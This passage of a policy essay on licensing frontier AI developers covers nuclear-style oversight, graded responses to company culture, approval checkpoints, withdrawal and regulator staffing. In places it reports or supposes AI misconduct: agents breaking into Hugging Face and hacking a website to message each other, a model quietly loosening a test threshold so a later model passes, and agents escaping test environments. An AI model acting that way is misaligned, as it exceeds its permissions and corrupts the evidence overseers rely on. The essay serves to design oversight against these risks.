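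Extra inspection can also show whether a company's excuses are true. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) describes a plant owned by the Arizona Public Service Company, which blamed the plant's falling ratings on isolated events and statistical flukes. The NRC sent more inspectors, who found several more problems of the kind the company had called isolated. The plant's ratings kept falling until the company replaced its senior managers.

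Two of the current rules would suit AI particularly well. White findings that a company identifies itself do not move its reactor into a worse column, which gives the company more reason to look for its own mistakes. And however much time has passed, a reactor can return to a better column only after inspectors confirm that the company has dealt with the problem. If the reactor is in column 4, the company must also keep the commitments it made.

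But the NRC links culture to its response only loosely. It usually asks for a culture assessment after a serious technical finding, when harm may already have occurred. It can also ask for one after a pattern of smaller findings, but this is slow. Under the May 2026 rules, 20 findings related to human performance within 12 months count as a theme. If the theme appears in three half-yearly assessments in a row, the NRC opens a formal issue, then typically waits another six months before requesting a culture assessment. The request would therefore come about 18 months after the theme first appeared, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

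Officials can also depart from the columns. The NRC lists 23 approved deviations since 2000. In 2015 it put the Monticello plant in column 2, although under the rules it belonged in column 4. This flexibility helps when a rule produces an absurd result, but an AI company under a graded system would lobby hard for the same treatment. The NRC publishes a signed memorandum explaining each deviation, and an AI regulator should do at least that.

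In March 2026 the NRC voted to loosen this system. The changes, with others made or planned since 2025, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes the cut to better plant performance, new technology and direction from Congress and the president. In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme were in the best category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC to justify its reforms and questioned whether it had adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

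The good ratings may well reflect safe plants, but they depend partly on what inspectors find, so ratings may improve just because a regulator inspects less. The reforms will also leave fewer documented minor findings, which makes a plant less likely to reach the 20 that count as a theme.

An AI regulator would have to connect conduct and proof more directly than the NRC does. It might use a scale like this one:

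| Finding about the developer | Proof required | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| No serious problem | Developer's tests, with outsiders repeating the most important | As requested, if the safety case supports it |
| One serious lapse, such as reporting an incident two weeks late | Outsiders repeat every test on which the main claim depends | As requested, with more frequent inspections |
| Managers pressed testers to leave out a bad result | Outsiders design and run the tests | Vetted customers only, with inspectors reading the logs directly |
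| Executives knowingly submitted false evidence | The regulator accepts no new application until the company has replaced those responsible | None |

### Three applicants

Hadley and Marlow, two more hypothetical developers, apply for approval at the same time as Pike. Hadley has a strong safety case, but inspectors find that two testers lost their bonuses after asking for delays. Marlow has a modest safety case. Its staff found several failures that they could not fully explain, and reported all of them. Pike has a strong safety case and a reasonable culture, but dozens of employees can copy its weights. The risk is again 1 in 100 a year if a safety case is unsound, and 1 in 100 if somebody steals the weights.

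| | Hadley | Marlow | Pike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk if the safety case is sound | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence that it is sound | 80% | 98% | 95% |
| Yearly chance of theft | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| **Total risk per 100,000 a year** | **221** | **50** | **251** |
| Scores for tests, culture and security | 95, 30, 75 | 65, 90, 75 | 95, 70, 20 |
| **Weighted score** | **78** | **72** | **75** |

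Marlow's estimate of its own risk is ten times Hadley's, but its total risk is less than a quarter of Hadley's. Under the weighted score, Marlow ranks last and all three are approved. The ranking by total risk depends on invented numbers, above all on how far the bonus incident should reduce confidence in Hadley, which no study has measured. If reviewers were still more than about 97% confident in Hadley's safety case, Hadley would be safer than Marlow.

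The other designs give different results:

| Design | Hadley | Marlow | Pike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims inside one safety case | Likely approval if reviewers believe Hadley's account of its culture | Narrow approval, or a request for more tests | Refusal if the case covers theft; possible approval if it does not |
| Separate minimum standards | Refusal | Refusal if the technical standard is strict | Refusal until security improves |
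| Graded response | Outside testing, then restricted use | Narrow approval with fewer repeated tests | Order to secure the weights before any expansion |

Hadley should have to rely on evidence that its managers could not influence. An outside assessor would write new tests and run them on a copy of the model that the assessor had checked. If the model passed, confidence in the safety case might rise well above 80%. Hadley's culture would still matter after approval, because the company would operate the filters and be the first to hear of incidents. Inspectors would therefore need direct access to its logs.

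Because Marlow reported its failures, the regulator can reasonably spend less time checking whether it hid others. But a good culture does not make a dangerous model safe, so it should not change the acceptable limit. If that limit were 1 in 100,000, Marlow's own figure would exceed it. The regulator could approve a narrower use that carried less risk while Marlow investigated the unexplained failures.

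**Pike** presents a different problem, because its weights are already on its servers and somebody could steal them even if the model never went on sale. Refusing the application or limiting Pike to vetted customers would leave most of the danger in place. The regulator needs the power to order Pike to delete spare copies, move the rest to safer storage and remove most employees' access. Withholding approval until Pike had done this would give it a strong reason to act quickly. If these steps cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2%, Pike's total risk would fall from 251 to 71 in 100,000.

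These cases support using more than one design. Minimum standards are best for security and rules of conduct, while broader findings about culture should determine how much independent proof the regulator demands. Developers should still put organisational claims in the safety case wherever a test result depends on them, so that reviewers know what to check. A regulator could use a weighted score to decide which company to inspect first, but should not use it in approval decisions.

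### The costs of a wrong decision

If a regulator wrongly approves a model, many of the people harmed may never have used it, and some may live in countries that had no say in the decision. The developer may be unable to compensate them because its assets and insurance are limited. If a regulator wrongly refuses a model, the developer and its investors lose money. Customers also lose the model's benefits, which could include finding a drug or repairing a hospital's software before criminals attack it.

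Suppose a year's delay costs $2 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. Refusing a model is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 2 in 1,000. Using the figures in the table, Hadley's model has an expected loss of $2.2 billion a year, so refusal is slightly better. Marlow's is $0.5 billion, so approval is better. Refusing Pike's model would avert only about $0.5 billion of its $2.5 billion expected loss, because the risk of theft would remain. A fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 would exclude all three models, however useful they were.

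Such calculations depend on putting a price on mass death. In 1946 an American appeals court, considering mining that threatened to undermine a railway, declared that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The $2 billion figure lets one group's profits offset another group's risk of death, and the court's principle expresses a reasonable objection to that, even though nobody could run an airline if they applied it literally.

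Wrongly refusing a model is also easier to correct than wrongly approving one. A refused developer can do more tests and apply again, but nobody can reverse a pandemic that an approved model helped cause. This favours refusal when the evidence is poor and the possible harm is very large. The case for refusal is weaker if a less careful competitor would then launch a similar model first. Every applicant has an incentive to make that argument, so the regulator should ask for evidence that such a competitor exists.

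Officials may not weigh wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals fairly. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know who signed the approval, but if they block one that would have led to a medical discovery, few people will notice. An official worried about blame may therefore refuse too often. There is also strong pressure to approve, because the applicants are among the richest companies in the world and can say exactly what each month of delay costs them.

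Johnson lists good reasons to distrust CERN's safety assessment of its collider: the people who wrote it had a stake in the result, the argument was complex, and CERN had abandoned an earlier argument after a leading physicist questioned it. But a court that stopped the collider for those reasons would have prevented the discovery of the Higgs boson, and the feared catastrophe has not happened. Distrust of the people making an argument is a good reason to get independent evidence, though it is only weak evidence that their conclusion is false.

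### Reasons and appeal

Because a finding of poor culture is hard to dispute, the regulator owes Hadley a full written account of the events that counted against it, including the requests for delay, the lost bonuses and what managers said about them. The regulator should also identify which claims in the safety case became less credible as a result. If it cannot connect the conduct to any claim, or to a duty Hadley will have after approval, the conduct should not affect the decision.

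Hadley should be able to reply before the decision becomes final. It might show that the testers lost their bonuses for another reason, or that colleagues who never asked for a delay lost theirs too. It could also accept the finding and supply evidence that does not depend on its managers. The regulator should say in advance what evidence would be enough. Similarly, when the NRC opens a formal issue about a pattern of findings, it must set out clearly what the owner has to do to close it.

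Witnesses also need protection. If only two testers asked for a delay, any detailed account will identify them to their managers. The regulator could give the full evidence to an independent reviewer and send the company a summary. Seeing only a summary makes it harder for the company to defend itself, so the regulator should not refuse approval on the basis of an anonymous statement alone. It should look for supporting records, such as emails or the dates of bonus decisions.

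An appeal should go first to officials who took no part in the original decision, and then to a court. Johnson argues that judges can handle such cases without mastering the science, and suggests that they compare what experts say about their own project with what those experts say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall considered the collider's risk negligible, but warned that financial experts had overlooked unlikely disasters and had conflicts of interest. A judge in an AI case could compare a developer's defence of its own tests with its criticism of a rival's.

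Some of Johnson's other signs would be less useful in an appeal. Almost every developer of advanced AI has a complex safety case written by people with a financial interest in approval, so these facts cannot justify treating one applicant worse than another. The court would need to consider what the particular company did.

The restrictions should normally stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise a developer could sell a model for months simply by disputing the decision. The NRC's inspection ratings likewise continue to count until its staff notify the owner in writing of a change. But a long appeal can ruin a company that turns out to be right, especially if its model becomes obsolete while it waits. The law should therefore set a short deadline for the appeal, perhaps 30 days, and require the regulator to lift any restriction it cannot justify by then.

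## At which points should approval be needed, and when should it be withdrawn?

Pike applied for approval when dozens of its employees could already copy the weights, so a refusal would have left most of the danger in place. A regulator can avoid this by requiring approval earlier, but it will then know less about the model when it decides.

### Five possible checkpoints

| Checkpoint | Evidence available | Harm it is too late to prevent |
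|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Training plans, tests of the previous model, security and emergency plans | None from the new model |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of the new model and records of its training | Theft during training, or an escape during testing |
| Before limited release | Logs of the model's work inside the company | Sabotage of the company's code or its next model |
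| Before general release | Logs from a few hundred vetted customers | Misuse by those customers or by anyone who stole their passwords |
| After a major change | The record of the approved version, plus new tests | Anything people have already made with the earlier version |

Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the company and its plans. It should ask whether the developer can protect the model's weights and test the model without causing harm. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were using an unreleased model in an internal evaluation. A checkpoint before internal deployment could have come too late to prevent that break-in, because developers run such evaluations to gather evidence for their applications for approval.

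The two full reviews should come before internal deployment and before general release. The developer would have to wait for written consent at each one, as at a hold point in nuclear licensing. The first review mainly covers what the model might do with access to the company's systems, and the second also covers how millions of strangers might use it. Limited release needs a shorter review, since the regulator already has a safety case and the developer can quickly cut off a few hundred customers.

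### Why internal use cannot wait for the launch

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer, predicts that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, and found almost no governance of that stage. Internal use has grown fast since then. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

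Internal copies of a model often have fewer safeguards than the public product. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs.

A model with that access could corrupt the evidence for later approvals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a model might slightly loosen a threshold in the software that scores safety tests. A reviewer approves the change because it is small. Months later, the company uses the same software to test a more capable model, which passes when it should have failed. A regulator that first reviewed the model at its public launch would receive the false result and might have no way of knowing it was false.

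Existing laws are vague about internal use. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act may cover more internal use than its focus on the market suggests, because it also applies to systems that a company puts into service for itself. Their reading is untested, and the detailed report on a model is due only when the developer places the model on the market.

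The start of internal deployment is also hard to date, because engineers may gradually come to rely on an experimental model. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on what the system does, or on the total computing power used to run it. The model's permissions would be a practical test. Larkfield would need approval before giving its model permission to change working company code, start a training run or read customers' data. Somebody has to grant each permission, so an inspector could find the date in the access logs.

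Anthropic has voluntarily committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If runaway self-improvement took six generations of models, as he supposes, the pauses would add up to 84 days. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a legal requirement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Either period would give reviewers time to work, but a waiting period ends on a set date even if they have found a serious problem. A requirement for approval would last until the developer had addressed the problem.

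### Keeping a safety case up to date

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. DeepMind intended the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months. The outside reviewers objected that it had not tied the four-month limit to anything measurable. They also pointed out that developers work hard to improve planning and awareness of context, since both make a product more useful. DeepMind would therefore be building the abilities that its argument relied on the model lacking.

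A safety case should name measurements that would show when one of its claims fails. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* notes that UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, already requires such indicators. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a safety case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, and the developer tracks the actual rate after release.

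Suppose Larkfield claims that its filter stops 99.9% of known attacks. Each week it runs 10,000 of them, so it expects about 10 to get through. If the alarm is set at 20, chance alone would trigger it about once in five and a half years. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to review the claim. But a test made of known attacks cannot detect a new kind, so certain events should also force a review:

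- someone publishes a new way past the safeguards;
- the model causes an incident or a near miss;
- a test shows an unexpected jump in ability;
- intelligence agencies learn of a new threat.

The safety case should also expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, in case nobody notices that it has become outdated.

Software can do part of the updating. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes repeating old tests on each new version, comparing the results with the previous version's, and automatically recording which version produced each piece of evidence. If Larkfield changed its model, the software could mark every claim that relied on the old tests as unsupported until new results arrived. A person should still decide whether the argument holds. The developer's model should not be able to edit this software, or it could hide evidence that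 it is unsafe.

### Which changes need fresh approval?

A change should need fresh approval if it could make a claim in the safety case false, or if the existing tests no longer cover how the model works. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach, naming additional tools and more computing power at use as possible reasons to update a report. But the developer judges whether a change is material. A regulator could leave less room for argument by putting examples in each approval. For Larkfield, they might look like this:

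| Type of change | Fresh approval | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The model may run code on outside servers | The model gets a calculator |
| More computing at use | It may work for ten hours, though tests covered ten minutes | Faster chips do the same calculations sooner |
| Further training | Customers may train it on their own data | It learns to write shorter answers and passes all the old tests |
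| Wider access | A service for 300 vetted customers opens to the public | Ten more vetted customers join |
| Safeguards | A new filter replaces the tested one | The existing filter blocks one more attack |

More computing power can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. A model that completes a hacking task in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A safety case based on single attempts would greatly understate the danger.

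Wider access matters most when the developer relies on safeguards. If one customer in 10,000 wants to misuse the model, a service with 300 customers will probably have no one like that, while one with 3 million will have about 300. An inability argument depends much less on the number of customers because, if it is correct, none of them could cause the disaster with the model's help.

Further training is harder to limit by amount. In their sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow further training using about 10% of the original computation before a new case is due. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that would be 10²⁵, about the amount at which the EU presumes an entire model poses systemic risk. A developer could also make a model ignore its safety rules with far less training. The regulator should therefore give more weight to what the training contains and to new test results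 than to the amount of computation.

Small changes can also add up. If each update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 2.9%, and the rules require approval only for increases of 3% or more, twelve updates will raise the score by 41% without a review. To prevent this, the developer should compare every new version with the one the regulator approved, as well as with the version just before it.

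### Withdrawing approval

A regulator should be able to suspend approval within hours if a central claim in the safety case fails and the possible harm is irreversible. It could then have a few days to give written reasons or lift the suspension. For a less urgent problem, such as an expired security audit, it could give the developer notice and time to respond.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Lieu and Moran, would require built-in shutdown controls. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, so a company whose model earned more than that could find it cheaper to pay.

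The bill's coverage also has gaps, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which came days before the bill. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, during which the department might not know about a dangerous system and so could not shut it down.

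Withdrawing approval can harm **customers who depend on the model**. In June, for example, Anthropic's American customers lost two models because of an export order aimed at foreigners. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' notes, and a power company might use one to find faults. If thousands of organisations rely on a model, officials may hesitate to withdraw its approval even when they should.

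The regulator can reduce this pressure by requiring a continuity plan before general release. Larkfield could keep the previous approved version ready, and customers with critical services could practise switching to it. If both versions had the same fault, switching would not help, but the regulator could order a narrower restriction, such as disabling one tool or limiting the model to vetted users. It might require Larkfield to block all questions about biology immediately and give the hospital two weeks to find a replacement.

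An order withdrawing approval should apply to the developer's own engineers as well as its customers. The model's past work would still be in place, so if the regulator withdrew approval because the model had sabotaged code, somebody would have to check the other code it had written, which could be most of the company's software.

Withdrawing approval no longer works once a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. An order to websites and cloud companies to remove the model would stop only some casual users. Publishing weights should therefore need its own approval, even if the developer has already been selling access to the same model for months.

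### Emergency readiness as evidence

Emergency plans, which Wasil and colleagues would count as evidence, prove little until someone tests them, as Larkfield's failed night drill showed. The safety case should make a claim that inspectors can test, for example that the company can stop every running copy within 20 minutes at any hour.

Shutdowns need to be fast because software can do great damage before people have time to meet. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A shutdown plan that took an hour would have been too slow to stop any of those orders.

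In an unannounced drill, inspectors could tell staff at 3 a.m. that an agent had escaped its test environment. Staff would have to find all the agent's copies, cancel its passwords, preserve the logs and reach a named government official who could act. Inspectors would time each step. They could also run an exercise with customers, in which Larkfield moved a hospital to the older model. Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. After three successes in three attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the same 95% confidence level used for model tests.

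Contacts with government are useful only if the company uses them. In May 2026, OpenAI models hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Reuters revealed this in September and reported that company officials had known for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A regulator should compare the times in the company's incident logs with when the company called officials. The regulator also needs a duty officer who can answer at night and has the authority to issue an order.

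### Can review keep up with frequent releases?

OpenAI published safety documents for major new models in July, September and November 2026. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about three months. If a regulator worked at that speed, a developer could replace a model before the review was finished. A safety case valid for four months would have one month left when the review ended.

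The review was slow mainly because its six members worked on it one day a week. They put in about 78 working days between them, so they could have finished in 13 days if they had worked full time. However, they had little contact with DeepMind and do not mention rerunning its tests. A regulator would need time for that, but it could start before the model was finished, much as British nuclear regulators comment on early drafts.

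Developers could also apply for approval of a **range of systems**. Larkfield might get permission to release any version that had the same tools and customers and stayed below fixed scores on a set of tests. Similarly, if a model stays below DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company already assumes that models built before the next round of tests will too. A regulator should not assume this, because a new version could be much more capable than the last. Every version should be tested on the same set before release, and reviewers should examine any that comes close to a limit.

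Staged access lets a developer release a model to a small group of customers while the review continues. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. If 1,000 customers each have ten conversations a day, the fault will appear about once every ten days, and the developer can look for it before millions of people use the model. This works for finding frequent, limited harms, but not for finding out whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

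The regulator could promise an answer on small changes within five working days. A missed deadline should not count as approval, although it did under the 1938 drug law. A developer that finds a way to bypass its filter should be able to block the bypass at once and notify the regulator afterwards, since waiting for permission would leave customers exposed.

Some models will still arrive faster than anyone can check them. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Prior approval would slow down models that go beyond an approved range. A company could still release an update every two months if the updates stayed within that range, but it would have to wait when a new model could do something dangerous that the last one could not.

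## What staff, money and access would the regulator need?

A regulator examining Larkfield needs people who can test a model, follow a technical argument, attack a computer network and interview nervous employees. Buhl and colleagues named the lack of capacity to review safety cases as one of three main obstacles to using them for advanced AI.

### Who would do the work

A review team of ten might have four model evaluators, two safety-case reviewers, two security testers, an organisational psychologist and a lawyer. Inspectors would work separately from this team, and most would be stationed at the developers.

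Model evaluators are probably the hardest to hire, because developers want the same people. Security testers who understand state hackers are also scarce. The nuclear and aviation industries have experienced safety-case reviewers, but few of them know much about AI. Psychologists and lawyers should be easier to find, since other regulators already train them.

The UK AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The ordinary US civil service scale reaches about the same level, so either government can offer perhaps a tenth of what a good evaluator could earn elsewhere.

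Some people accept the pay cut because they think the work matters. That has been enough to staff one institute in London, but may not be for a dozen countries competing for the same few hundred specialists. Companies also hire policy experts. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, one writer has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Another writer joined the California office that receives incident reports from developers.

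### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a regulator supervises six developers, and each submits six releases a year for review. If each review takes ten people six weeks, the 36 reviews require 2,160 person-weeks. A full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, so the regulator needs 49 reviewers. Four resident inspectors at each developer add 24 people, for a total of 73.

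Sixty person-weeks per review is a guess, but not an excessive one, since the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about 16 person-weeks and covered much less. The British institute's attack team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring, The Star reports. But finding one hole in a model's safeguards is much faster than establishing what the model can do.

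Testing a model takes time, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of an expanded US testing centre. Evaluators have to experiment with the software around the model to bring out its full ability, then go through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it failed only because a test question was faulty.

The estimate depends most on the number of releases. In 2026 OpenAI released at least four major models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic made at least six available outside the company: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Some of these went only to selected organisations. Requiring one full review before internal deployment and another before general release would double the number of reviews.

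The costs in the table use IFP's figures. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then adds the costs of support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

| Reviews per developer each year | Total reviews | Reviewers | Reviewers and inspectors | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (OpenAI's models, reviewed once) | 24 | 33 | 57 | $29 million |
| 6 (Anthropic's models, reviewed once) | 36 | 49 | 73 | $37 million |
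| 8 (OpenAI's models, reviewed twice) | 48 | 65 | 89 | $45 million |
| 12 (Anthropic's models, reviewed twice) | 72 | 98 | 122 | $62 million |

These totals leave out the cost of inventing new tests. IFP would spend $24.6 million a year on tests and standards, which would bring the second row to about $62 million. Court appeals and secure buildings would cost extra.

The estimate also assumes that applications arrive evenly through the year. About 41 of the 49 reviewers are at work in an average week, enough for four reviews at a time. If all six developers applied in the same fortnight, two would wait about six weeks for a team.

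### How existing bodies compare

The US testing centre, CAISI, has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP counts $15 million because the centre also received a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself.

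| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative regulator, 36 reviews | 82, including support staff | $37 million |
| CAISSI (US) | At most about 43, at IFP's cost per employee | $15 million, including the loan |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 in 2025, across all its duties | Part of the European Commission's budget |
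| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | 2,868 in 2021 | $879 million in 2021 |

Britain already employs more technical specialists than the illustrative regulator would need, so a government that wanted one could afford it. Britain's AI Security Institute could not simply take on the job, because its staff also do research, for example on how chatbots change people's political opinions, and they do not inspect companies or decide applications. The EU's AI Office also has duties other than reviewing the most dangerous models, including supporting European AI companies.

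The nuclear commission had about 30 employees for every American power reactor, though they also regulated fuel, waste and the medical use of radiation. The illustrative AI regulator would have about 14 employees for each developer. There is much more to supervise at a developer than at a reactor, and it changes faster, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

American budgets are rising slowly. The president asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum it needs to be useful. IFP thinks the centre would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, and that plan doesn't include licensing. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte told a House hearing in July that the centre needed closer to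 $100 million. He had proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

### What the regulator must be able to see

A large staff is of little use if the developer decides what the regulator can examine, so the law should give the regulator at least the following rights.

| Access to | Purpose | What the law should guarantee |
|---|---|---|
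| The model without its safeguards | To learn what a thief, or a user who got past the filters, could do | The same version that the developer wants approved |
| Training records | To look for poisoned data and see which behaviour the training rewarded | Data sources, changes and the names of those who approved them |
| Internal tests | To find results that the developer left out | Every run, including abandoned ones |
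| Computing | To run enough trials | Free use, as fast as the developer's own testers get |
| Staff | To hear what managers don't mention | Private interviews with people the regulator chooses |
| Secure facilities | To test weapons-related abilities and discuss state secrets | Suitable rooms and cleared staff before the first application |

Training records are the largest gap in access today. The Star reports that the British institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained, but the institute's website describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies explain their methods in general terms but keep the records to themselves, which would leave the institute unable to find poisoned data.

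The regulator's need for computing power is easy to overlook. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run is a long task that costs $50, the test costs $150,000. IFP's formula would give the illustrative regulator only about $70,000 of computing for each review. Britain's institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but those machines can run a private model only if the developer provides the weights. It is safer and cheaper to test on the developer's own servers, at the developer's expense.

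The review period should start only when the developer has provided everything on the list. Otherwise a company could hold back its test logs until the fifth week of a six-week review.

### How governments restricted their own testers in 2026

The American centre also faced obstacles within government. In late June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

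The halt is partial. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, still lists some of the centre's work, including an entry on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, released in August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But companies and the public have lost a regular source of independent results on American models, and outsiders can no longer check whether the centre's methods are sound.

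Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will tone down findings the industry dislikes. Others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A licensing law could protect the regulator from such pressure by giving its director a fixed term and letting it publish findings without the White House's permission.

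The June executive order also gives tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff. IFP adds that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release, even though Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking skills.

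In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which had been the only foreign government body to test the first Mythos in April.

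The administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days between the first report of the request and the return of access. A delay that long would take up 40% of a six-week review. The institute could only wait, because it depends on developers' consent. A British law would only partly solve this, because Britain could refuse to let a company sell an untested model to British customers but could not force an American company to defy its own government.

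### Ways to build capacity

**Special pay** is the most direct remedy. IFP suggests using existing federal powers to pay senior scientists above the ordinary scale. A government will never match the largest private offers. Giving 20 specialists an extra $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, as much as Congress now gives the whole centre. Large pay differences can also make other staff leave. A regulator would do better to reserve special pay for the few skills it cannot otherwise get, and to hire psychologists and lawyers on normal terms.

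Secondments bring in people who would never join the civil service permanently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". It already takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. But if reviewers stay for only two years, a team of 49 has to replace about 25 a year. If each newcomer needs three months to become useful, the regulator loses the equivalent of about six full-time reviewers. A reviewer who hopes to return to a developer may also hesitate to refuse its application, which is part of the wider problem of regulatory capture.

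Industry fees could free the regulator from depending on Congress for money each year. The nuclear commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In the illustrative estimate, a fee of about $1 million per review would cover all costs except developing new tests. But charging for each review would let developers save money by bundling several changes into one application, which would make each review harder. A fixed yearly charge would avoid this and would also pay for inspectors in years with few releases.

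Countries could share the work, with one leading each review and the others checking the parts that worry them most. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and the British and American bodies have tested models jointly. But if every country uses the same tests, they will all miss the same faults. The September dispute also showed that one government can suddenly cut off the others' access. Each country would need enough staff of its own to repeat the most important tests, and a written agreement on access would be safer than relying on goodwill.

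Private companies can build some of the tests, which saves scarce government time. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which it developed with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a regulator using such a test on Meta's models or its rivals' would need to examine the questions itself.

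AI tools could save the most time. Software could compare a 300-page safety case with the developer's logs and flag every claim that is inconsistent with them. If this cut each review from 60 person-weeks to 40, the regulator would need 33 reviewers instead of 49.

The best AI tools, however, come from the companies under review, and a model may share the blind spots of another model from the same developer. Using a rival's model would mean sending the applicant's secrets to a competitor's servers. The regulator could avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own machines, though it would probably be less capable. Whichever model they use, staff should test it by hiding known faults in some of the files and counting how many it finds. If it misses 5 of 50, they should not rely on it alone for any claim that could decide an application.

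### When a review is not finished in time

Even a well-funded regulator will sometimes miss a deadline. Suppose it receives 36 applications a year but can finish only 30 reviews. The law could treat the other six as approved, treat them as refused, or give the regulator more time.

Under approval by default, the rule in the 1938 drug law, six unreviewed models would go on sale every year. Companies would also have a reason to apply when the regulator was busiest and to answer its questions slowly.

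A deadline can weaken a review even if missing it does not lead to automatic approval. Since 1992 the US drug regulator has collected fees from companies in return for meeting target dates for its decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before those dates were more likely to run into safety problems later. The agency disputed their analysis. If the analysis was right, time pressure led reviewers to approve some drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

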